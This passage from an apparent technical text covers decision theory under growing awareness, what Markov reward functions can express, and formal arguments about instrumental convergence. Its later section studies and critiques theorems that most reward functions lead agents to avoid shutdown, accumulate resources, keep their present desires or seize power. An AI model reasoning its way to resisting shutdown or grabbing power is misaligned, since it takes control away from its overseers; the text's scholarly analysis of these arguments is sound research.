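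Another axiom keeps the agent's ranking of lotteries over old outcomes fixed, so the old utilities carry over too. With these probabilities, breaking the egg into the bowl and breaking it into the saucer had the same expected utility in the old table, 3.8. The old columns now contribute 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 to each act, so any difference between the two must come from the new column. If a hard-boiled egg leaves shell in the bowl, an outcome worth 2, but does no harm in the saucer, an outcome worth 4, then the saucer has the higher expected utility, 3.82 compared with 3.62.

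The rule also covers new acts, which split every old state into finer ones. Each old state becomes a set of new states, and these sets keep the old states' relative probabilities. In a third kind of discovery, the agent assigns a positive probability to a state it had considered impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever were breeding there. They knew about both the bowls and the fever but saw no link between them.

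The theory doesn't determine whether the new state should get a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify where an agent's first probabilities should come from either. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) add an assumption that narrows down the new probabilities further.

### When the ratios should change

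Becoming aware of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who knows that the local cinema will show a French or a German film tonight, considers German twice as likely, and then realises that the language may be easy or difficult. Suppose this person has always known that most of the audience are beginners in both languages and that German films tend to have harder dialogue. Once they consider difficulty, these facts make a German film seem less likely than before.

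Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. Their restricted version preserves the ratio of A's probability to B's if the new propositions are incompatible with both, or if conditioning on the new propositions would leave the ratio as it was. In the cinema example, "easy or difficult" covers every case, so conditioning on it changes nothing. The second condition is then met only if the agent's new ratio equals its old one, which doesn't tell the agent what the new ratio should be.

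In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Anna Mahtani (2021) gives two cases that have the same logical form but seem to need different answers. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. Someone is singing in the shower, and the guest thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. The guest then realizes there may be another tenant. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The person then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

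| Case | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | landlord, 0.4 | Bob, 0.4 | another tenant, 0.2 |
| Coin toss | heads, 0.5 | lion, 0.3 | Stonehenge, 0.2 |

The figures are illustrative, but they follow the pattern most people would find sensible. The unrestricted rule fails in both cases. "The singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" each began at 0.5, so they must stay equally probable, which leaves nothing for another tenant. Applying the rule only to incompatible propositions doesn't help, because the landlord must still be as probable as "a tenant" and as Bob, so those two must again be equal.

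The restricted rule works in the singer example, where it requires only that the landlord and Bob stay equally likely. In the coin example, it requires heads and lion to stay equally likely. If Stonehenge is given a probability of 0.2, heads and lion each fall to 0.4, and the person now believes that a fair coin will land tails 60 per cent of the time.

Mahtani concludes that no refinement of the rule will work, and that a model of awareness growth must include the agent's dispositions towards propositions it has not yet considered. Presumably the coin-tosser was always disposed to give tails one half, whatever the engraving. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues instead that the agent must first work out how its possibilities have changed, and only then extend its beliefs to the new ones. On either view, the agent needs to know what its old probabilities were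 based on. The coin's fairness supports the probability of tails, not of lion, but the agent cannot tell this from the probabilities alone.

An agent may also be less sure of its old probabilities than reverse Bayesianism assumes. Schipper (2025) shows that if the agent is even slightly unsure of them, a discovery can lead it to switch to a different set of probabilities. It may then appear to violate reverse Bayesianism even though it applied the rule to each set it was considering.

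### Framed contingencies

The economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin let probabilities depend on how a description divides the possibilities. In their 2010 model, which Karni and Vierø summarise, a description is a partition of the state space into finitely many events, and the agent evaluates only acts whose outcomes do not vary within any of these events. Each event E has a weight v(E), and its probability under a partition is

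P(E) = v(E) ÷ Σ v(F),

where the sum runs over all the events F in the partition. The weight of an event need not equal the total weight of its parts. Suppose "rain" has a weight of 2, "snow" 1 and "dry" 3, but "cloudy and dry" and "sunny" have a weight of 2 each:

| Partition | Rain | Snow | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow, dry | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Rain, snow, cloudy and dry, sunny | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

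In Ahn and Ergin's model, splitting "dry" into two kinds of dry weather raises the total probability a person assigns to dry weather, as in Tversky and Koehler's experiments on unpacking. Rain remains twice as probable as snow because neither was split. Utilities do not change. In Karni and Vierø's model, by contrast, the parts of a split state must together have the same probability relative to the other old states as the original state did. Ahn and Ergin's model better describes people who overlook things, but such people will pay more for a bet on dry weather merely because somebody listed two kinds of it.

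### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, lets both states and outcomes change. The agent moves between contexts, each with its own state space, outcome space and preferences over all functions from states to outcomes. To compare contexts, an observer treats each of the agent's states as a set of finer "objective" states, and each of its outcomes as a set of finer objective outcomes. The agent need not think of them this way.

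The framework covers both expansion and refinement. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station on an island may at first overlook tsunamis, or may consider them without distinguishing the directions they could come from.

Dietrich proves that an agent's preferences satisfy six axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility in every context and revises its utilities and probabilities by three rules:

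- **R1.** The utilities of outcomes that appear in both of two contexts change only by an increasing affine transformation, u′(x) = a · u(x) + b, with a > 0.
- **R2.** The probabilities of events that appear in both contexts all change by the same factor.
- **R3.** Enough objective events, such as sequences of coin tosses, keep the same probability in every context to divide the possibilities into events as improbable as one likes.

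Three of the axioms apply conditions like Savage's within each context. The agent can rank all the acts without cycles, is not indifferent between all of them, and ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event it supposes to have occurred. The other three connect contexts. One extends the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever the weather is dry, the agent's preference between them must not depend on how many states it divides dry weather into. Under another, which of two events the agent would rather bet on must not depend on the prizes, even if its outcome space has changed.

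The last axiom replaces Savage's requirement that states be endlessly divisible. The agent only needs to be able to refine its states when necessary without changing its existing preferences, for example by considering three rolls of a die, which have 6³ = 216 possible results. It can therefore have a finite list of states in every context, as the cook does. If there is only one context, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

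R2 depends on the sure-thing principle holding across contexts as well as within them, which Dietrich admits is debatable. Mahtani's examples show that much also depends on how the observer classifies a discovery. If "tails" was a coarse state that included Stonehenge, the discovery splits it, and R2 does not constrain the relative probability of heads and lion. If the old state was only "lion", Stonehenge is an addition, and R2 keeps heads and lion equally probable. The theorem allows sensible answers in both of Mahtani's cases, but only after someone has decided whether each discovery is a split or an addition.

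### What R1 keeps and what it leaves open

Suppose a cook's possible breakfasts have the utilities in the first column below. The cook then realises that an omelette may be well seasoned or too salty, so these two outcomes replace "omelette". R1 allows both of the revisions shown.

| Breakfast | Before | Revision 1 | Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Toast | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Porridge | 5 | 5 | 20 |
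| Omelette | 6 | – | – |
| Well-seasoned omelette | – | 8 | 12 |
| Salty omelette | – | 0 | 8 |

The second revision doubles the utilities of nothing, toast and porridge and then adds 10, which changes only the scale. In every column, toast is as good as a 40 per cent chance of porridge and a 60 per cent chance of nothing: 2 = 0.4 × 5 and 14 = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10. R1 preserves such comparisons among the old outcomes.

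It does not specify the utilities of the two kinds of omelette. In the first revision, the old value of 6 is the average of 8 and 0 if three omelettes in four are well seasoned. In the second, both kinds are worse than toast, although "omelette" used to be the best breakfast on the list. Dietrich calls an agent "classical" if its coarse utilities are always averages of finer ones, as in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, but the six axioms don't require this. It is hard to see how an agent could have averaged the utilities of outcomes it had not yet distinguished.

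One might hope to choose the scales so that each outcome keeps one number in every context. Dietrich shows that this is not always possible. Suppose a cook thinks of different breakfasts on different days:

| Context | Nothing | Toast | Porridge | Omelette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Wednesday | 0 | – | 2 | 3 |

Any two days share only two outcomes, and the better one is the same on both days, so R1 holds. On Monday, toast is as good as a one-in-two chance of an omelette. On Tuesday, toast is as good as a one-in-two chance of porridge, and on Wednesday, porridge is as good as a two-in-three chance of an omelette. Tuesday's and Wednesday's preferences together imply that toast is as good as a one-in-three chance of an omelette, which contradicts Monday's. Rescaling Wednesday's utilities to match Monday's would mean they no longer match Tuesday's,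 so the cook's utilities really have changed.

This cannot happen if all the contexts share two outcomes that the agent does not value equally, because those two can fix the scale in every context. An agent that only adds outcomes to its original list can therefore keep a single scale, but one that splits outcomes may lose the shared outcomes it needs to do so.

R2 leaves similar gaps. Dietrich's example is someone who considers a war between two countries likely but thinks it unlikely that either country would attack the other. If this person first gives "war" a probability of 0.3, then splits it into the two possible attacks and gives each 0.05, the probability of "peace" rises from 0.7 to 0.9. R2 permits this because "peace" is the only state that survives the split. An observer who knows that the old and new descriptions cover the same events may see such an agent reverse its choices,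 even though the agent never changes its ranking of two acts that it conceives in the same way as before.

### Expecting one's values to change

R1 and R2 compare an agent's views before and after a discovery. An agent may also expect to discover something without knowing what. London and Mohseni attribute two principles for this situation to Steele and Stefánsson. Under awareness reflection, an agent's current probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after its awareness grows. If it thinks further reflection is equally likely to leave its probability at 0.8 or 0.4, its probability now should be 0.6. Under preference awareness reflection, an agent should not expect its preference rankings to change.

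The second principle is reasonable if it concerns average values, but too strict if it requires that a reversal in ranking be improbable. Suppose the cook now values an omelette at 6 and porridge at 5, and thinks reflection has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the omelette's value to 4 and a 40 per cent chance of raising it to 9. The average is still 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, so the cook has no reason to revise the value today, even though the ranking will probably reverse.

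In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, in which acts are propositions that an agent can always divide further. They require an act's current utility to equal the utility the agent expects it to have, on average, after considering it in more detail. From this and a few other assumptions, they prove that refining one of the agent's best acts has strictly positive expected value if refining it uses up nothing the agent values.

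Suppose act A is worth 6 and the only alternative is worth 5. The agent expects to find two equally probable versions of A, and thinks good and bad news about them are equally likely:

| Result of reflection | Version 1 of A | Version 2 of A | Average | Best act available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Bad news | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5, the alternative |

The two averages have a mean of 6, as the principle requires. But after reflection the agent can pick the better version of A or switch to the alternative, so it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. The theorem assumes that the agent is uncertain about the results over a continuous range, so exact ties between the two versions have probability zero. It also assumes that deciding to reflect is not evidence about anything. If each round of reflection loses the agent some utility and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent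 should stop once the next gain would be smaller than the loss.

In the paper's main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. At first they can only imagine dividing it somehow or fighting for all of it. Each considers these acts equally good, and both believe that any gain for one is a loss for the other. After some thought, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" then splits into one division that is better for both than they had expected and another that is worse for both, and they can choose the first.

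London and Mohseni extend this to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If refining an act changes the players' payoffs independently and by zero on average, both can expect to gain in the best equilibrium of the new game. This doesn't hold in chess or poker, where the rules guarantee that payoffs are zero-sum.

Refinement can also settle a conflict between values without anyone having to weigh them. Suppose telling a friend the truth scores 8 for honesty and 4 for compassion, and saying nothing scores 2 and 6. If telling the truth gently scores 8 and 7, it is better than saying nothing on both values. The theorem shows that such an option may appear, but not that it always will.

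The proof assumes that the agent can choose which version of the act to perform. Distinguishing salty omelettes from well-seasoned ones is useful in this way only to a cook who controls the salt. Much of the gain therefore comes from finding new options rather than from changing values. The arborist, for example, wanted seeds all along. The theorem also measures the gain by the utilities the agent will have after reflection, so it assumes that the agent trusts them. Someone who expects a salesman to guide their reflection may predict that they will come to value the salesman's product more, but they should not value it more now. This violates the principle about averages, so the theorem does not apply.

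### States that stay unlisted

An agent can try to leave room for discoveries by adding a catch-all, such as Machina's state "none of the above". London and Mohseni do something similar with acts, so that finding a new option only refines the catch-all act. If the cook had started with 0.72 for "good", 0.18 for "rotten" and 0.1 for "something else", discovering the hard-boiled egg would split "something else", and the other probabilities would not need to change. But the cook would have had to choose the 0.1 and the utilities before knowing what "something else" contained.

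Hindsight makes this difficulty easy to underestimate. The economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent modelled the Federal Reserve as weighing three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of the theories in 1960, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of those two a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski (2026) argue in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that both belonged in a residual state with no label.

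Their own proposal is to stop treating the state space as a list that a state is either on or off. Each state s gets a degree of membership μ(s) between 0 and 1, and so does the residual state r. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership do not have to add up to 1, so the agent can raise one without lowering the others. Dominitz and Manski want a decision rule to meet three conditions, the first of which they state for cases where r has zero membership:

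- If one act is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in at least one, the rule must not rank it lower.
- Outcomes in states with zero membership must not affect the choice.
- If the rule picks an act that would be best in state t, it must still pick an act that would be best in t after the membership of t goes up.

They extend three standard rules by multiplying the utility in each state s by that state's degree of membership, μ(s). The first rule picks the act with the highest total Σ μ(s) · u(f(s)). The second is minimax regret with each regret multiplied by μ(s). Both meet all three conditions. The third, maximin with weighted utilities, meets the first condition but can fail the other two.

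If every utility is positive, a state with zero membership gives every act a weighted utility of 0. That is then the minimum for all of them, so weighted maximin treats all the acts as equally good. It can fail the third condition as well. Suppose someone has to choose between taking the bus and walking:

| Act | Rain | Dry | Worst, if μ(rain) = 0.5 | Worst, if μ(rain) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
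| Bus | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Walk | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Dry weather has full membership throughout. When rain has a membership of 0.5, the rule recommends the bus, which is the better act in the rain. Raising rain's membership makes the rule recommend walking. Dominitz and Manski illustrate this failure with negative utilities, but their example doesn't work because the failure requires positive utilities. When utilities are negative, a higher membership makes a bad state count as worse, as it should. The failure occurs because multiplying a utility by a weight makes the recommendation depend on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. The other two rules avoid this because they depend only on differences in utility between acts.

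Under the first rule, using degrees of membership instead of probabilities makes little difference. If the degrees have a finite total, dividing each one by that total gives probabilities that lead to the same choices. Adding a new state then lowers all the old probabilities by the same factor, which is again reverse Bayesianism.

Minimax regret gains more from weighting by membership. In the earlier example of a bet on rain, the rule switched to the sure option once the bookmaker's disappearance was added as a possibility, because the bet's largest regret was then 7 and the sure option's was 6. If rain and dry weather have full membership and the disappearance has a membership of 0.2, the bet's weighted regret if the bookmaker disappears is only 1.4, and the rule still recommends the bet. It switches only if the membership of the disappearance is above 6/7.

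Nobody knows what the acts would lead to in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski suggest setting limits on how much better one act could be than another there. Suppose the bookmaker's disappearance is not on the list, and the agent believes that in the residual state the sure option could be anywhere from 2 units worse than the bet to 20 units better.

| Membership of the residual state | Bet's lead in weighted total | Largest weighted regret of bet | Largest weighted regret of sure option |
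|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 2.1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | −2 to 2.4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | −6 to 2.8 | 8 | 6 |

At 0.05, both rules recommend the bet. At 0.2, the weighted total no longer ranks the two options, while minimax regret still favours the bet. At 0.4, minimax regret favours the sure option. This is a version of the precautionary principle, which says to prefer safe options to those that may bring unpleasant surprises. Dominitz and Manski apply it to climate policy, where warming may exceed every existing model's forecasts.

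They plan to study whether people can supply degrees of membership in practice, and concede that it may be hard to assign one to the residual state. The limits seem even harder to set, because an agent that cannot describe the residual state has little basis for choosing 20 over 200. At a membership of 0.05, going from 20 to 200 would by itself raise the bet's largest regret to 10 and reverse the recommendation.

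## What a reward function can express on a given set of states

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts over many steps and receives a numerical reward at each one. A reward function is the rule that sets these rewards. It must assign the same reward to any two situations that count as the same state, so the choice of states limits which goals a designer can give an agent. That choice also affects arguments about how agents with unknown goals would behave, because those arguments rely on counting goals over a list of states.

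### Markov decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions A
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the weight of a reward that comes one step later.

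These states differ from Savage's in that each action helps to determine the next state, whereas Savage's agent has no influence on which state is true. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy π selects an action for each state. The value of following it from state s is

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′),

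where the sum runs over the possible next states. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent looks for a policy with the highest possible value. The long-run value of a single action is what the agent gets by taking that action now and following the best policy afterwards.

### When merging states preserves the best policy

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects a robot handles, so designers often merge states. Bisimulation, the strictest standard for doing this safely, allows two states to merge only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each merged state.

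*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) ranks five ways of merging states from strictest to loosest, starting with bisimulation. Of the looser kinds, one requires merged states to have the same long-run value for every action, another requires only that they share a best action and its value, and a third requires only that they share a best action.

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a lift and enters the left or the right corridor. In either corridor, it can deliver a parcel or turn back. After either action, the task ends once the robot has received any reward still due. Let the discount factor γ be ½.

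| Case | Left: deliver | Left: turn back | Right: deliver | Right: turn back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 now | 0 | 2 one step later | 0 |
| 2 | 1 now | 0 | 1 now | 0.5 now |
| 3 | 1 now | 0 | 10 one step later | 0 |

In case 1, bisimulation rules out merging the corridors because their immediate rewards differ. But a reward of 2 one step later is worth ½ × 2 = 1 now, so every action has the same long-run value in both corridors, and merging them does no harm. In case 2, the value of turning back differs, but delivering is best in both corridors and worth 1 in each, so the robot still behaves correctly after merging. In case 3, delivering is best in both corridors but is worth 1 on the left and 5 on the right. If the corridors were merged, the robot would deliver in whichever one it entered, but it would have no reason to go right at the lift.

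Cases 1 and 3 differ only in the size of the delayed reward. A merger based on long-run values can therefore be safe for one goal but reduce the reward the agent can earn under another, even if the world works the same way. A merger that satisfies bisimulation stays safe under any new reward function that treats the merged states alike. The looser standards also require the designer to know the best long-run values, which usually means having already solved the problem.

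Few situations are exactly alike, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied mergers of states that are merely similar. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the long-run value of each action differs by at most ε between any two merged states. The best policy for the merged problem then loses at most

2ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

in the original problem. The proof shows that merging distorts the long-run value of an action by at most ε ÷ (1 − γ). One action may look too good by that amount and another too bad, so the agent can lose twice as much by choosing the wrong one. Adding up such losses over all future steps gives the second factor of 1 − γ.

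With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, out of a highest possible value of 10. If ε is 0.05 or more, the bound allows a loss of the full 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows a total loss once ε reaches 0.005, so the guarantee is weakest for agents that care about the distant future. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

### Tasks that need more history

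The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be thought of as maximising accumulated reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this by describing tasks without mentioning reward, then asking whether any reward function could express them. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no reward function on the given states can express.

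One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Imagine a robot that alternates between a kitchen and a hall whatever it does, and can sweep or mop in each. Its owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and does not mind which. Let k(sweep) be the total discounted reward from the kitchen if the robot always sweeps there, and define k(mop), h(sweep) and h(mop) similarly, with h for the hall. The values of the four policies are

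- acceptable: k(sweep) + h(mop) and k(mop) + h(sweep)
- unacceptable: k(sweep) + h(sweep) and k(mop) + h(mop).

The two acceptable values have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable values cannot both be higher than both unacceptable values, whatever the rewards are.

The owner can solve this by including the robot's last job in the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot switches jobs. With γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies receive nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so each has a value of 9. The unacceptable policies receive nothing.

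In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state gives only the robot's position, no reward function makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. If the state also includes the last move, a reward function can do this by penalizing each change of direction.

Some of the inexpressible tasks are less troubling. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of them requires the agent to prefer one policy to another that differs only in a state neither policy ever reaches. No reward could distinguish those two policies, but most designers would not need one that did. The sweeping and mopping example is more serious because the owner can see the difference between good and bad behaviour.

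Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists. A policy's value is a sum over all pairs of states and actions, in which each pair's reward is multiplied by the discounted number of times the agent is expected to encounter it. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and a standard algorithm can solve all the inequalities together. In tests on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, reward functions could express fewer of the tasks when the acceptable policies were less alike.

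They also proved that, even when several environments share the same states and actions, a task may be expressible in each of them separately but have no single reward function that works in all of them. A designer who has the right list of states but is unsure how the agent's actions affect the world may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward function.

### Later work on richer goals

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives exact conditions for agents that see only a stream of observations. As Abel and Ho (2026) summarise the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a Markov reward function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth, roughly, putting the same step before two possible futures shrinks the difference in their values by the discount factor and changes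 nothing else about how they compare. The robot owner's preferences violate this axiom if the description of a step leaves out earlier jobs, because mopping is the better next job after sweeping but the worse one after mopping.

Not every finite environment has a task that no reward function can express, although Abel and Ho restate the 2021 theorem as if every one did. With one state and two actions, a reward function can favour either action or treat them equally, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

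Different reward functions can express the same goal. Suppose a marathon runner earns a bonus for each improvement in speed but pays no penalty for slowing down. The runner can collect bonuses forever by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this by giving each state a potential Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This changes the reward at each step but not the best policy.

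Some goals need more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. The robot's owner could count sweeping and mopping separately and require a total of at least 4 for each. With γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies score about 5.3 on one count and 4.7 on the other, while the unacceptable ones score 10 and 0. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives axioms for rewards in strict order of priority. An agent with such rewards could put safety first and use speed only to break ties.

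Other researchers keep a single reward and add memory. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a rule for updating the memory when the agent detects certain events, and a rule that sets the reward for each update. The cleaning robot needs only three memory states: no job yet, last swept and last mopped. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses reward machines for tasks that depend on history. Ordinary reward machines give fixed rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary at random.

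The memory can also record the agent's own progress. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), the state includes a "stock" that tracks past rewards, so the agent can pursue goals such as keeping its total reward within a range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies when a "preference memory" can summarise everything in the past that matters to the agent's preferences.

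A short summary of the history is useful because there are so many full histories. Including the last job in the state roughly doubles the cleaning robot's number of states, but recording 20 jobs in order multiplies it by 2²⁰, or about a million. If the state is the complete history, every policy maximises some reward function, as in Shah's construction. The agent also cannot reuse what it learned in one state, because no state recurs.

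### What "most goals" would lead an agent to do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that survival, resources and some other things are useful for such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. To work out which actions serve most goals, however, we need a way of counting goals, and the count depends on the set of states.

Suppose one option lets an agent choose between two end states and another leads to a single end state. If we draw the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the first option is best with probability 2/3. Now divide the single end state into three versions that the agent can choose between, and draw a reward for each in the same way. There are now five end states, so the probability that the first option is best falls to 2/5.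 The principle of indifference has the same problem, because the probabilities it assigns also depend on how we divide the possibilities.

Dividing a state has a different effect if the agent cannot choose among the new versions. If chance picks one of the three, the second option is worth the average of their rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single reward. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first option is best with probability 13/18, or 72 per cent. If the agent does not care which version it gets, all three should have the same reward, and the probability stays at 2/3.

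Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count goals without assuming that rewards are independent. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. If the rewards for three end states are 3, 2 and 1, there are six assignments, and four of them put the 3 in the option that has two of these states. More generally, if the larger option contains a copy of the smaller one, swapping the rewards of the smaller option with those of its copy turns every assignment that favours the smaller option into one that favours the larger. So at least as many assignments favour the larger option as favour the smaller one, which is what they mean by "most".

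Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well the agent can do from there on, scaled to a single step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can reach either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. Since models often represent shutdown as a single final state, Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding it, at least for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They conjecture that agents which care enough about the future would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

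In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reverses the result by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. Three such states are enough to raise the power of Dreamland to 3/4, and if the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if we accept this conclusion, developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one harmless state and another, but that reply relies on what the agent cares about, not on the number of states.

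The second reply seems right, and it leaves Turner and colleagues a partial defence. An agent that is switched off cannot choose anything, so describing shutdown in more detail does not give it more options, whereas in Dreamland it remains active. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide the states in which the agent is running. If the agent cares only about whether it has delivered a parcel, thousands of those states may count as one.

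Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent's likely values by reassigning them. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more assignments that favour crime, but does not make the person more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but think good ones may be hard to specify. Thorstad is more confident that training will prevent catastrophic goals, partly because GPT-4o rejected harmful plans when asked about them. This is weak evidence because Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences did not predict how hard they worked.

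In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws a separate random value for each complete world the agent might bring about. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds that the agent is biased in three ways: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and towards keeping its present desires.

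What counts as an outcome can affect whether an agent prefers to change its desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires, after which it will choose a. If only the prize matters, the agent never strictly prefers to change. If it may also care about whether its desires change, there are three possible worlds: a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones. If the utilities of these worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, changing is best one time in three. Gallow favours the three-world description because a real agent may care about what it does as well as what it gets.

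The bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

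These biases also depend on how finely someone divides the worlds. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for an act with a certain result. If we divide that result into three equally likely worlds, the measure falls to about 0.58, although the act is the same. Drawing each world's value independently also means that two worlds that differ by a speck of dust are no more likely to have similar values than two worlds with nothing in common.

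In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis that power is useful for most goals. He fixes a finite set of outcomes and draws utility functions at random from a distribution that stays the same when the utilities of any two outcomes are swapped. He concludes that the thesis is true in a precise sense, but that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The thesis is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when it has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

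One reason may be that some comparisons do not require counting. If one option lets an agent bring about everything that another does, and more, then the first is at least as good for every utility function over those outcomes, however finely we divide them. Absolute power, which lets the agent bring about any outcome, has this advantage over every alternative. But the comparison fails if outcomes include how the agent brought them about. "A cure for cancer, found after taking over the laboratory" is then a different outcome from "a cure for cancer, found with permission", and an agent that prefers the second strongly enough will ask for permission.

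## Translating a utility function into a new model of the world

A designer may find a list of states on which a utility function expresses the right goal, but the agent may replace that list as it learns. The agent may then have a new ontology but a utility function that assigns values only to the states of the old one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

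De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can predict the results of its plans, but it can't rank the plans until it has translated its utility function.

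Designers could avoid the crisis by preventing the agent from changing its model, but that would make the agent much less capable. They may also be unable to write a new utility function by hand, because they may not understand a model the agent has learned from experience. A goal that refers only to the agent's sensor readings would survive the change, but it has other problems, which the next chapter covers.

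### How the new states relate to the old ones

Suppose a robot looks after a pond, and its designers have given it a utility function that assigns 6 units to every spotted frog and 2 to every striped one. The robot then learns something that changes how it classifies frogs.

| What the robot learns | New categories | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted frogs are two species that look alike | spotted species 1, spotted species 2, striped | 6, 6, 2 |
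| Markings only reflect the season, so it stops recording them | frog | 5 if three frogs in four are spotted, 4 if half are |
| Frogs belong to genetic species A (80% spotted) or B (30% spotted), and it stops recording markings | A, B | 5.2, 3.2 |

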